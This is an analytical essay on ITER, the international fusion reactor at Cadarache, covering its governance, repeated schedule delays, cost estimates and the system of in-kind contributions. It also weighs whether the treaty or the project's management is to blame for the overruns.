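# ITER's contributions in kind and the management failures of an intergovernmental project

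## What ITER is, who runs it and how far it has slipped

ITER, originally the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, is a fusion experiment under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Seven members are building it together: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They contribute rather little money and mostly provide parts, which each member's own industry makes at home and ships to France for assembly. When the members signed the founding treaty in 2006, they expected to switch the machine on in 2016. Under the current schedule, research will start in 2034. Some people blame the delay on the treaty and its system of contributing parts instead of cash, some blame the project's managers, and others point to the difficulty of the machine and unreliable national budgets. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants several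 governments to run a research body together, for instance on AI safety.

### The machine and its purpose

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which in practice requires extremely hot fuel. Evroux (2026), in *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the threshold for deuterium above 100 million degrees Celsius. Fuel that hot is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into charged particles, and no solid vessel could hold it. A tokamak uses magnets to keep the plasma off its walls. A 2012 Scientific American feature, *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy*, likens the device to a metal doughnut wrapped in coils whose magnetic fields squeeze the plasma as it heats.

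A bigger tokamak can generally hold a hotter plasma, but it also needs stronger magnetic fields, and copper coils would use more power to produce them than the fusion generates. ITER's designers chose superconducting coils, which carry very large currents without resistance when liquid helium cools them to about four degrees above absolute zero. These coils are expensive, and according to Scientific American it was clear by 1985 that neither superpower could build a tokamak large enough to yield net energy.

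ITER's stated goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. Physicists call the ratio of the two Q, so the target is a Q of at least ten. Q counts only the heat that goes into the plasma, not the electricity that the magnets, refrigerators and pumps use. The whole site will draw from about 110 megawatts of electricity to brief peaks of 620. Scientific American's statement that ITER will make ten times the energy needed to run it is therefore too generous, and the machine will not generate electricity. Reaching the target would still be a large step, because by March 2026, on Evroux's count, only one experiment had produced more energy from fusion than went into starting it. That was an American laser experiment in 2022, not a tokamak.

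Two milestones recur in the project's history. First plasma is the first time the operators run the machine with hot ionised gas inside. It is a test, but for most of ITER's life it served as the completion date. Deuterium-tritium operation comes years later and is the real purpose, because only that mixture, of two heavy forms of hydrogen, will produce substantial fusion power in ITER. Deuterium is common in sea water, but tritium is rare, radioactive and expensive, so the operators will use it only after the machine has worked on safer gases.

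### From Geneva to Cadarache

The idea for ITER came from the summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. The two leaders nearly broke off their arms talks, then agreed at five in the morning on a joint statement that committed them to very little. Near the bottom was a pledge to develop fusion energy for the benefit of everyone. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives motives that were at least as much political as scientific: to ease the tension of the arms race and to begin drawing the Soviet economy into the world's. Fusion suited this purpose because the two sides had roughly equal knowledge of it.

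The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe then began designing the machine together. They first estimated that it would cost $5 billion to build, but by the mid-1990s a more thorough accounting had doubled that. Congress doubted the technical basis and thought the reactor too big and too expensive, and the United States withdrew in 1999. The remaining partners hastily redesigned the machine at about half the size and half the cost. Further scientific results persuaded the Americans that the smaller design would work, and President George W. Bush announced their return in January 2003. China and South Korea joined that year, and India joined in December 2005. Canada, which had taken part in the negotiations since they began in 2001, left at the end of 2003.

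By then the talks had stalled over the choice between the two remaining sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Russia and China favoured Cadarache, the United States and South Korea favoured Rokkasho, and the deadlock lasted eighteen months. Ministers ended it in Moscow on 28 June 2005 by choosing Cadarache.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists the favourable terms Japan received for coming second. Europe agreed to support a Japanese nominee as Director-General, the head of the future organisation. It also let Japanese suppliers provide some of the parts it would otherwise have provided itself, worth about 10% of the construction costs. Japan's own contribution was also about 10%, so Japanese industry could expect roughly twice the work that Japan's share alone would have brought. Europe accepted more Japanese staff than that share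 would justify, and each side agreed to put €339 million into joint fusion work in Japan.

Kaname Ikeda, a Japanese diplomat, took charge of the project in November 2005, and Osamu Motojima, a Japanese fusion scientist, succeeded him in July 2010. Governments had agreed that the first chief executive would be Japanese as part of the deal over the site, before they finished writing the treaty under which he would work. This limited the choice to one country's candidates, though it doesn't show how well Ikeda did the job.

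The seven members signed that treaty, the ITER Agreement, in November 2006, and it has been in force since October 2007. According to GAO, any member except the European Union may withdraw after ten years, but a member that withdraws still owes all the parts and cash it promised for construction.

### Who answers to whom

The treaty created the ITER Organization, a central body at Cadarache responsible for designing, licensing, assembling and operating the machine. The Director-General runs it and is its legal representative. French law classes ITER as a nuclear installation, so the Director-General is responsible for nuclear safety on terms the French regulator sets. The negotiators expected about half the staff to be direct employees and the rest to be seconded by the members.

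The ITER Council sits above the Director-General. It is made up of senior officials of the seven members and usually meets in June and November. Its main powers, according to ITER's annual report for 2021, are to appoint the Director-General and to approve the overall cost and schedule and each year's budget. Members must first try to reach consensus, and some questions need unanimity, including the main management structure and the voting rules themselves. On other questions, the rules drafted in 2006 give Europe three votes during construction and every other member one, and a decision needs six of the nine. Europe bears nearly half the cost, yet the other six members can outvote it if they all agree, while Europe needs only one ally to block them. Decisions on compliance with French regulation are an exception, because they require Europe's consent as host.

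Two standing committees advise the Council, one on science and technology and one on management. Their recommendations can have some influence. FuseNet's *ITER Council Meeting reports successes and concerns* describes Motojima, after hearing from both committees, calling for a realistic recovery plan with 318 milestones to meet by the end of 2013. The treaty also requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to judge whether the ITER Organization has been managed soundly. The 2013 management assessment became by far the best known.

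The domestic agencies, one in each member, buy most of the reactor. ITER describes them as having their own staff, budgets and contracts with industry. Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. The American agency is a project office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, under the Department of Energy, and depends on annual funding from Congress. Europe's agency is Fusion for Energy. Its *F4E 2025 Final Accounts* (2026) list its main source of revenue as a contribution from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, set each year in the EU's general budget. The United Kingdom dropped out of the European side of the project after Brexit, and Switzerland became a member of Fusion for Energy on 1 January 2026.

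A factory that makes a piece of ITER answers to the domestic agency that placed the order, and the agency answers to its own government. The Director-General answers to the Council, which the same governments control, but has no power to give a domestic agency orders. Under the treaty, the ITER Organization sets the milestones, and each member manages the cost and timing of its own parts within them. The negotiators also planned for the ITER Organization to place field teams in each member's territory to check quality and handle schedule changes. The teams were to handle those changes "in consultation with" the agencies, which falls short of authority over them. When a Scientific American reporter asked Harry Tuinder, then ITER's chief legal adviser, whether Motojima ought to have the authority to force members to deliver, Tuinder replied that this would degrade the very relationships the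 project was trying to strengthen.

### How far the dates have moved

Large projects measure their progress against a baseline, which ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) defines as a reference plan with agreed scope, schedule and cost. ITER had no baseline for more than three years after the signing, and the dates it announced then were provisional. ITER (2008) reported in June that the Council had agreed on 2018 for first plasma, two years later than the original plan, but only "for planning purposes". A year later ITER (2009) gave the end of 2018 as a working basis, with deuterium-tritium operation in 2026. Physics and Physicists' *Fusion Dreams Delayed* (2009), a blog post quoting a news report in *Nature*, puts the first experiments relevant to power at the end of 2025, five years later than the date set at the signing, which implies an original date of about the end of 2020.

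The staff hoped for approval of a full baseline in November 2009 but did not get it. Clery (2009), in *ITER Fusion Reactor Faces New Delay*, reported that some Council members thought the 2018 date unrealistic, and his sources said the cost might be up to double what the partners had agreed to. The Council gave the staff three months to provide the earliest and latest possible dates.

Approval took eight months. ITER (2010) then announced first plasma for November 2019 and gave no other date for it in the press release. According to an account at IPFN, a fusion institute in Lisbon, November 2019 was the early end of the project's range, and the analysis of uncertainties put the late end at July 2021. Within a few years first plasma had slipped to late 2020. GAO found in 2014 that the US Department of Energy had told its own project office to plan on 2023 instead.

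In the next revision, ITER (2016) announced in June that first plasma would come in December 2025, and ITER (2016) added in November that deuterium-tritium operation would follow in 2035. The members approved that schedule but approved the cost only provisionally, because each government still had to get the money through its own budget.

In July 2024 Pietro Barabaschi, by then Director-General, presented a plan with no separate first-plasma step. Research would start in 2034 with a more complete machine, the magnets would reach full energy in 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation would follow in 2039. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* measured the delay from the old first plasma date of 2025 to the new start in 2034, a gap of nine years. ITER compared later stages and reported delays of three years for full magnetic energy and four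 for deuterium-tritium operation. Barabaschi had a reason to prefer the smaller numbers, but his slides, *The ITER Project* (2024), described the 2025 event as a brief, low-energy test with minimal scientific value. Four years is therefore the better measure of the delay to what the members are paying for, although it leaves out the fifteen years already lost.

ITER (2024) reported in November 2024 that the Council had endorsed the overall approach. By June 2026, the project was carrying out what is now called Baseline 2024, according to ITER (2026).

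The cost figures need more care than the dates because some cover the whole project and others a single member. Agence Europe's *ITER to start work in 2018 most likely with increased budget* gives the 2001 estimate as €5 billion to build the reactor and another €5 billion to run it. The 2010 baseline raised the construction estimate to about €15 billion. *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010) divides this into €6.6 billion for the European Union and around €1.4 billion ($1.8 billion) for each of the other members. The €1.4 billion is 9% of the total rather than a figure from any member's accounts, and three years later the US Department of Energy estimated the American part at $3.915 billion.

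In 2016 ITER's managers asked for a further €4.6 billion. An outside panel found the 2025 date reasonable but not the requested budget (*Report supports ITER's delayed schedule but not its ballooning budget*, Physics Today, 2016). The ITER Council set the increase at just under €4 billion, on top of the €18 billion already funded (*ITER governing council pushes schedule back five years and trims budget*, Physics Today, 2016).

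| Announced | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation | Cost: whole project | Cost: one member only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, at signing | 2016 | about end of 2020 | €5bn to build, €5bn to run (2001 estimate) | US: $1.122bn (2005 estimate) | Scientific American; Physics and Physicists; Agence Europe; GAO |
| June 2008 | 2018 | no new date | under outside review | US: $1.45bn to $2.2bn | ITER; GAO |
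| June 2009 | end of 2018 | 2026 | no figure | no figure | ITER |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | about €15bn to build | EU: €6.6bn; others: about €1.4bn each | ITER; *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* |
| April 2014 (schedule then in force) | 2020 | 2027 | no figure | US: $3.915bn (2013 estimate) | GAO |
| June 2016 | December 2025 | no new date | €18bn plus just under €4bn | no figure | ITER; Physics Today |
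| November 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | provisional approval, no figure | no figure | ITER |
| July 2024 | no separate step; research starts in 2034 | 2039 | €5bn more, for the ITER Organization alone | no figure | ITER; Physics World |
| October 2025 | no change | no change | no figure | EU: €25.8bn, up €4.2bn | Feore |
| May and June 2026 | Baseline 2024 in force | 2039 | €18bn to €22bn to build | no figure | Evroux; ITER |

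The figures in the last two rows cannot have been calculated on the same basis. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, takes the €25.8 billion from a warning by the European Court of Auditors, and that figure covers Europe's bill alone. The top of Evroux's range for building the entire reactor is almost €4 billion lower, although Europe is responsible for less than half of the construction. Evroux's range looks very like the 2016 sums carried forward, €18 billion and then €4 billion more, while the auditors' estimate is recent and may include other years and other kinds of spending.

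There is also no reliable total to replace them. The project keeps its accounts in its own currency, and Ikeda (2008) valued construction at 3,578 kIUA (thousands of ITER units of account). That valuation is separate from what each member actually spends at home on its parts. Scientific American judged in 2012 that the true cost might never be known, and the later figures give no reason to revise that judgement.

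When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, deuterium-tritium operation, the project's main experiment, was planned to start in about fourteen years. In 2016 the planned start was nearly nineteen years away, and in 2024 it was about fifteen years away, no closer than it had been eighteen years earlier.

Since then the date has held. ITER (2025) reported in November that the project's indices of schedule and cost performance had both stayed above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, which means it did slightly more work than planned, for slightly less money. The indices are measured against Baseline 2024, so they exclude earlier delays and cost overruns. Installing the nine large modules that form the ring of the reactor's vacuum vessel currently sets the pace for the whole schedule. The sixth went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News'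 *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh was installed on 25 and 26 November 2026, with less than five centimetres of clearance on either side, and that the last two are expected by the middle of 2027.

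## How a member pays with parts instead of money

Europe owes five elevenths (45.46%) of the cost of building ITER, and each of the other six members owes one eleventh (9.09%), according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). Once the machine is running, Europe's share of the costs will drop to 34%, Japan and the United States will pay 13% each, and the other four members will pay 10% each.

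The treaty lets members contribute in cash or in kind. Garant's *Article 8 Resources of the ITER Organization*, a legal database's copy of the clause, defines cash contributions as payments into the ITER Organization's budget. Contributions in kind cover components, equipment, materials, services and seconded staff. According to Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?*, one reason to prefer parts to money is that swings in a member's currency do not change the value of its contribution.

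ITER usually puts the in-kind share at nine-tenths. In the ITER Organization's *Future with Fusion Energy* (2026), this means nine-tenths of the machine's components. *ITER Project* (Farineau, 2011), a set of slides from the ITER Organization, gives almost the same split, with 89% for parts and 11% for cash. According to the slides, by June 2011 the members had signed for parts worth 2,012 kIUA (thousands of ITER units of account), about 70% of the in-kind total, which implies a total of about 2,900 kIUA.

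Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* put the in-kind share at more than 80% in 2016, but the share is smaller when measured against the cost of the whole project. *Money talks* (Dulon, 2011) reported a ceiling of 4,700 kIUA for construction. Parts account for 2,900 kIUA, which leaves more than a third for everything else, though the ceiling may include money that nobody expects to spend.

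Members' cash pays for the ITER Organization's staff, its own purchases and the assembly of the parts. The organization hires the assembly contractors, including the firm that will weld the vacuum vessel from 2027. In 2024 it spent €711 million: €348 million on direct investment, €189 million on staff and €175 million on other costs. Members contributed €386 million in cash that year and parts and services worth €216 million. The in-kind share was far below nine-tenths, but this is only one year, and one would expect work to move from the factories to the site late in construction. The central staff is also larger than first planned. In 2001 the designers expected it to reach about 200 professionals and as many support staff, but by 2024 it numbered 1,057.

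### Putting a value on each part

Before the members could divide the machine among themselves, they needed a value for every piece. They couldn't use market prices, because most of the pieces had never been made and the same work costs different amounts in different countries. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) describes the method the design team used. The team split the machine into about 85 packages, each roughly the size of one industrial contract, and asked companies and laboratories in the participating countries what each package would cost to make. The team then recalculated the estimates using world market prices for standard materials and a single set of labour rates.

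The team expressed the results in ITER units of account, each worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. The ITER Organization updates the unit's value in euros every year using a European consumer price index. A unit was worth €1,552 in 2010 and €2,082 in 2024. This protects a member's credit against general inflation, but the prices of superconducting wire and nuclear-grade welding may not change at the same rate as consumer prices.

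The design team did not expect the credit for a part to match what the member spent to make it. The team's standard wage was about 20% above the European average and 20% below the Japanese one. A Japanese factory that needed exactly the standard number of hours would therefore spend more on wages than the standard assumed, while a European factory would spend less. ITER warned that converting a package's value into a member's currency would not give the member's actual cost. The companies had given their estimates without bidding against one another, and the figures left out shipping costs.

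The negotiators used these values to divide the work before the treaty was signed in 2006. A member that owed 9.1% of the machine had to supply parts whose values added up to that share, according to the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*. Members receive credit for a part's assigned value, whatever they spend to make it, so they keep any savings and get no extra credit for overspending.

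The United States learned early that its share could cost much more than the project's figures indicated. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) reports that the American government first used those figures to estimate its share at $513 million, then raised the estimate to $792 million after consulting American industry. Even without the $101 million included for running the American project office, the new estimate was about a third higher than the first. Contingency and inflation brought the total to $1.122 billion. These estimates were made before the treaty was signed, so the ITER Organization's later problems cannot explain the increase.

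This way of valuing parts is also why ITER has no single price. The ceiling of 4,700 kIUA came to €7.3 billion at the 2010 exchange rate, but that figure measures credit. Europe alone expected to spend €6.6 billion at the time, about twice its share of the €7.3 billion, although its figure may include expenses that earn no credit. The ITER Organization has also given a hypothetical figure of about €13 billion, the cost of construction if European factories made everything. A spokesperson quoted in Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* explained that the members calculate the actual cost of their parts by different methods and do not report the results to the ITER Organization.

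### Ordering by drawing or by function

Once a member has a part on its list, the ITER Organization has to specify what it wants. It can do this in three ways, which differ in who designs the part and who is responsible if it does not work.

In a build-to-print order, the ITER Organization supplies the complete design. The factory makes its own workshop drawings from it and may request changes, but the ITER Organization must analyse and approve each change. If the factory follows the design and the part fails to perform, the ITER Organization is responsible.

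In a functional order, the ITER Organization states what the part must do and supplies some explanatory drawings. The supplier designs the part and is responsible for its performance. According to Farineau, this design work falls to the domestic agencies, which normally pass much of it on to industry.

A detailed-design order lies between the two. The ITER Organization produces the main design and its supporting analysis, the supplier works out and checks the details, and they share responsibility.

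Suppose a support bracket cracks during testing even though the factory made it correctly. Under a build-to-print order, the mistake is in the ITER Organization's drawing, so the member has a good case for compensation. Under a functional order, the member has to redesign the bracket at its own expense. Functional orders therefore expose a member to more risk, but they also let it start with less design information from the ITER Organization, whereas a build-to-print factory cannot start until the drawings are finished. The companies that gave estimates in 2001 made no allowance for late drawings because they assumed that all the necessary data would arrive on schedule.

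A functional order also makes it harder to fit parts together. The supplier chooses what goes inside the part, but other members supply the adjoining parts and need to know this part's dimensions, weight and connections before they can finish their own designs. The ITER Organization therefore has to fix these interfaces early, even when nobody has designed the part yet.

### One American order, from signature to credit

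A procurement arrangement turns an item on a member's list into an order. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) is one such agreement between the ITER Organization and the American project office, and Motojima approved it in November 2012. It covers two diagnostics, which are instruments that measure the plasma. One shines lasers through the plasma to find its density, and the other picks up microwaves from the electrons to find their temperature. The order also includes the structure for equatorial port 9, an opening in the side of the machine that holds these instruments.

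The arrangement values the work at 4.45539 kIUA, or about €6.9 million at the 2010 rate. The United States earns that much credit regardless of what its contractors charge. The arrangement works much like a functional one, since the American side carries out both the preliminary and the final design before production begins. The ITER Organization reviews the designs along the way.

Port 9 must also hold a European camera system, which the American office has to fit in alongside its own instruments. But the arrangement mentions other domestic agencies "for information purposes only", so it does not oblige Europe to do anything. If the camera arrived late or turned out too large, the American office would have to raise the problem with the ITER Organization, which has its own agreements with Europe.

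The next step is a contract with industry, under the procedure in *Annex A to Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012). The American office buys under American procurement law. At least twenty working days before it invites bids, it must send the ITER Organization a description of how it will choose a supplier. The ITER Organization has fifteen days to object, and if it does not reply, the office may go ahead. ITER Organization staff may advise on the technical side of bids and can object to a supplier of parts that matter for nuclear safety, but they do not normally look at the prices.

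After that, the ITER Organization deals with the factory only through the American office, which arranges all contact with suppliers and sends a monthly progress report. In 2001 the design team had planned a tighter arrangement, in which a national team in each participating country would supervise the factories and belong to the same legal entity as the central team, to give "a direct and effective line of accountability". Domestic agencies would have handled only the legal and financial aspects of the contracts. Under the treaty, they took on the technical supervision as well, although they are not part of the ITER Organization.

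The ITER Organization still has powers of inspection. Manufacturing cannot begin until it has accepted an inspection plan, in which it marks the tests it wants to attend. At certain hold points, work stops until it gives clearance. If it is worried about quality, it can ask for an unscheduled inspection, but it must give its reasons and agree the date with the American office. American export controls can add 60 to 90 days' notice for visitors of some nationalities. For safety-critical items, the American office must also give French nuclear inspectors access to the factory, including for unscheduled inspections.

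The American office bears the risk of loss or damage until the parts reach the site. Europe, as host, pays for transport to the site from the port or airport at Marseille. The ITER Organization takes ownership after a preliminary acceptance check and is then responsible for installation, with American technical help. The American side must repair manufacturing faults for two years or until first plasma, whichever comes first. On those terms, the warranty on a part accepted in 2025 would expire seven years before research is due to start.

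The ITER Organization grants credit in stages, based on a list of milestones agreed by the parties. The American office submits evidence as it reaches each milestone, and the ITER Organization has 45 days to approve or refuse it. If it does not respond in time, the milestone counts as approved. If it refuses, the office has 30 days to submit a recovery plan. The ITER Organization can therefore withhold credit for poor or unfinished work, but this does not stop payments to the factory, which come from the American budget.

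If the American office cannot deliver and cannot agree on a recovery plan with the ITER Organization, the Organization may cancel the order, buy the parts itself and charge the office the actual cost. This is a stronger sanction than withholding credit, but the money would still have to come from the government that failed to deliver.

### How the members divided the machine

The 85 packages of 2001 later became about 140 planned arrangements, partly because several members wanted a share of the same technology. The designers had already considered splitting every package between suppliers, even where that raised the cost, so that each participant could work on all the technologies specific to fusion. They also thought that, in some cases, one supplier could not produce enough.

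The clearest example is the conductor for the toroidal field coils, the large D-shaped magnets around the plasma chamber. The conductor is superconducting cable inside a metal jacket, and every member except India makes some of it. According to the 2020 figures in the ITER Organization's *Domestic Agency Procurement Highlights*, Japan makes a quarter, South Korea and Russia about a fifth each, the United States 8% and China 7.5%, which leaves about a fifth for Europe.

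By mid-2011 China, Japan and Russia had each built a production line to put the cable into its jacket. Europe and the United States were starting theirs, and South Korea was negotiating with Japan. Japan had signed its arrangement in November 2007, and the United States signed one for the same material almost nineteen months later, in June 2009.

The finished conductor goes to Europe, which winds it into ten coils, and to Japan, which winds it into nine. Japan also makes the steel structures for all nineteen coils and ships some to Europe. A European coil therefore depends on a Japanese structure and on conductor suppliers in several countries, and a fault or delay at any of these suppliers can hold it up.

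The central solenoid, the magnet at the centre of the machine, drives the current in the plasma. Its production is divided more simply. Japan makes the conductor and the United States winds it into modules. NucNet reports that each module took more than two years to make and that five are in place. This arrangement requires only one handover between members, but the American factory cannot wind anything until the Japanese conductor arrives.

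Three members share the divertor, the assembly at the bottom of the chamber that takes away heat and waste gas. Europe makes the inner targets and Japan the outer ones, which face the most intense heat. Russia makes the dome between them and tests the heat-facing components from all three. Europe is also responsible for the 54 cassettes that hold these parts. Japan and Russia each supply eight of the 24 microwave tubes that heat the plasma, Europe supplies six and India two. Europe and South Korea divide the sectors of the vacuum vessel.

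The ITER Organization keeps a running total of the credit each member has earned.

| Member | Share of construction | Credit by end of 2024 (kIUA) | Share of credit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.46% | 656.9 | 36.35% |
| Japan | 9.09% | 357.6 | 19.79% |
| China | 9.09% | 190.0 | 10.52% |
| India | 9.09% | 184.8 | 10.23% |
| South Korea | 9.09% | 174.2 | 9.64% |
| Russia | 9.09% | 133.0 | 7.36% |
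| United States | 9.09% | 110.4 | 6.11% |
| Total | 100% | 1,807.0 | 100% |

Japan has earned about twice the credit its share would suggest, probably largely because Europe passed some of its own orders to Japanese suppliers as part of the deal over the site. Members earn credit at milestones and their parts fall due at different times, so the United States could have a low figure without being late. Together, the members have earned a little over 60% of the 2,900 kIUA implied by the 2011 figures, although the ITER Organization has revised many of the values since then.

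### A design change that one member has reason to refuse

In a fictional example, a member whose share is one eleventh agrees to supply a large component and expects to pay its industry €150 million. The work proves harder than expected, and the bill rises to €250 million. The member's credit for the component is fixed, so it pays the extra €100 million alone. If all seven members had paid cash into a common budget, this member's share of the overrun would have been about €9 million.

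Making each member pay for its own overruns gives it a strong reason to prevent them. But the rule causes problems when the best decision for the project is expensive for one member.

Suppose engineers at Cadarache then find a better way to connect this component to its neighbours. The change would cost the first member €20 million and save the others €60 million, a net saving of €40 million. A manager with a common budget would approve it, and the first member would gain about €3.6 million, its eleventh of the net saving. With fixed credit, the same member loses €20 million and gains nothing. Its officials have already had to explain a €100 million overrun to their government, so they have good reason to refuse.

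The other members could solve the problem by paying the first member between €20 million and €60 million, which would leave it better off and still save them money. But someone has to arrange the payment, and the ITER Organization never receives the €60 million saving. The domestic agencies that no longer need to spend the money keep it, and each would rather another agency paid.

The sums are also hard to check, because the Director-General does not see what the members actually pay for their parts. If the first member said that the change would cost €35 million, and the others said that it would save them only €30 million, the change would look like a waste of money and the Director-General could not prove otherwise.

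The Director-General also cannot impose the change alone. To amend the American diagnostics arrangement, for example, both sides must sign a further agreement. Minihane's annex does not settle in advance who will pay if French nuclear rules change after signature, and the two sides must agree on this through the project's change procedure.

In practice, credit is a little more flexible than in the example, because the ITER Organization adjusts credit values every year to reflect refinements to the arrangements and extra investment caused by design changes. A member that accepts an expensive change may therefore receive more credit. But its factory must be paid in money, and extra credit helps with that only if it reduces something else the member owes. The project later set up a reserve fund that could pay for such changes in cash.

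## The view that the treaty is to blame

The fullest case against the treaty comes from Robert Iotti, a nuclear engineer. Nominated by the United States, he became chair of the ITER Council, which governs the project, in January 2014, after more than six years on the committee that advises it on management. That July he submitted *Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti* (2014) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He attributed the delays to several causes, including a jump in commodity prices between 2005 and 2010, the novelty of the machine and management failures, but he said that some of the most difficult problems came from the treaty itself.

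His argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: The Director-General is responsible for the whole machine but has no direct control over the domestic agencies, which hold the money for its parts.
- Premise 2: What is good for the project is often bad for a particular agency, especially when a design change would cost that agency money it does not have.
- Premise 3: Any member can block a decision that affects cost or schedule.
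- Premise 4: Disputes therefore drag on, and the wait delays other work and raises its cost.
- Premise 5: All this follows from the treaty, which the members cannot realistically change.
- Conclusion: ITER would have run late and over budget under any Director-General.

Iotti thought the problem was difficult but soluble, and he did not go as far as the conclusion. He was working on ways for the ITER Organization and the agencies to make joint decisions without amending the treaty. He also had some reason to favour this diagnosis, since a fault in a treaty reflects less badly on the people who sit on its Council. The premises are still worth checking one by one, because most concern the contents of the treaty, which anyone can read.

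### Responsibility without control

The treaty's text supports the first premise. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) makes the Director-General responsible for the "quality and fitness" of the parts. Article 7 also requires the Director-General to control the timing and results of each year's work. But the same article grants management authority only over the ITER Organization's own staff, and no clause places the domestic agencies under the Director-General.

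The negotiators saw the difficulty, and the documents they agreed alongside the treaty, which the European Commission reproduced in its 2006 proposal, include two ways round it. An agency could hand all technical control of a contract to the ITER Organization and only pay the bills, or, in exceptional cases, let the ITER Organization run the contract itself. Both required the agency's agreement, so the Director-General could not take control of a contract from an unwilling agency.

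The earlier example of a member refusing a useful but costly change illustrates the second premise. A real dispute of this kind was under way when a Scientific American reporter visited in 2011 or 2012. The Indian delegation and other members disagreed about where a pipe should end. A compromise was technically impossible, so the Council passed the matter to Director-General Osamu Motojima, who sat down with his deputies to negotiate with the Indians. If one company had owned both ends of the pipe, an engineer would probably have settled the dispute.

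Gunther Janeschitz, who helped redesign the machine in the late 1990s, told the same reporter that the members had fought over the big components while small items such as connections were never assigned to anyone. The rushed redesign was partly to blame. A central buyer could also have forgotten these items, but with a budget it could have ordered them once somebody noticed they were missing.

### What one member can block

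Iotti told Congress that decisions on cost or schedule need unanimity, "or at least Members' best efforts to achieve consensus", and that one member's refusal is enough to stop them. Iotti described the requirement accurately, but a single refusal can stop only some decisions.

| Decision | Rule in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Appointing, replacing or reappointing the Director-General | Unanimity |
| Total budget for each phase, and how far the annual updates may depart from it | Unanimity |
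| How the members share the overall cost | Unanimity |
| Main management structure and number of staff | Unanimity |
| Staff rules and financial rules | Unanimity |
| Amending the treaty | Unanimity in the Council, then ratification by every member |
| Moving a part from one member to another | Consent of the members concerned, then consensus or a weighted vote |
| Annual budget and annual update of the schedule and cost estimates | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |
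| Appointing senior staff | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |

Any member can veto an increase in the total budget, and every large delay at ITER has eventually required such an increase. The negotiators also agreed on a possible extra contribution of 10% of the construction value, but the members had to approve its use unanimously. No single member can block the yearly update of the schedule, however, because it goes to a weighted vote if consensus fails.

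According to Science (2014), the 2013 management assessment found that the Council acted as though every decision needed unanimity. The assessment judged the effect on cost and schedule to be devastating. Part of the veto that Iotti complained of was therefore a custom, which the Council could have dropped without amending the treaty.

The custom had some logic, though, because a member that loses a vote still controls its domestic agency and its budget. The Council could vote to bring forward the delivery of an American magnet, but that would not oblige Congress to pay for the overtime. The treaty provides no court that could compel Congress either. Disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to arbitration only if the parties agree. Members may well have thought it pointless to outvote the one government whose cooperation they needed.

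Premise 3 needs rewording to meet this objection. Whatever the voting rules, a member can block a decision that requires its own money or factory. This applies to most design changes. It does not apply to decisions that cost no member very much, and when the Council left those unsettled for lack of unanimity, the fault lay with the members' representatives rather than the treaty.

The draft rules of procedure from 2006 added another obstacle to making decisions between Council meetings. The chair may seek a decision in writing within thirty days, but any member's objection stops the proposal, even if it could pass by weighted vote at a meeting.

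### A toy calculation

When every member has a veto, a change can fail often even if each member is likely to accept it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the seven members accepts a proposed change with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The change passes only if all seven accept it, which has a probability of 0.9^7, or about 48%.

If acceptance by any five of the seven members were enough, the change would pass 97% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that all seven accept (0.478), that exactly six do (0.372) and that exactly five do (0.124). Under the weighted vote in the draft rules, which gives Europe three of the nine votes and requires six to pass, the change would pass 95% of the time. Nearly all the failures under that rule would occur when Europe and at least one other member refuse.

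For unanimity to pass 90% of changes, each member would have to accept with a probability of about 98.5%.

The model leaves out most of what diplomats do. Members bargain, the proposer rewrites the change, and the members that gain can compensate the one that loses. A proposal that fails in June can return in November, so many vetoes would show up as delays rather than refusals. Members also tend to like or dislike a proposal for the same reasons, which makes unanimous acceptance more common than the model predicts. But the model could also understate the effect of vetoes, because engineers may never propose a change that they expect a member to refuse, and those changes go unrecorded. The model also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a veto can stop either.

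Giving every member the same probability is also unrealistic, because the member that has to pay is the one likely to object. If it accepts with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.99, the change passes 28% of the time under unanimity and almost always under a majority of five. But the part would still not be changed if the objector lost the vote and then declined to fund it, so the calculation probably exaggerates how much a different voting rule alone would have helped.

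### Good years and bad years under one treaty

One objection is that the treaty has not changed since 2007, so it cannot by itself explain why the project's performance has. Iotti testified that the project had been meeting only about half its milestones until shortly before he spoke, but that it met virtually all of them in the first five months of 2014. The treaty and the Director-General were the same throughout. Five months is a short period, as Iotti admitted, and the project had set the milestones for itself in a new annual plan, but there have been longer periods of good performance since 2015.

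A defender of the treaty view could answer that the treaty makes the project depend on the members' goodwill. Work goes well when they choose to cooperate, but the Director-General has no means of making them. The events of 2015 fit this reading. Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General that March, wrote in *Nature* that he had taken the job only on condition that it carried full authority over the project. The members agreed to a joint board of the central team and the agencies, but the agencies kept their separate legal status, and the members could take back the authority they had granted.

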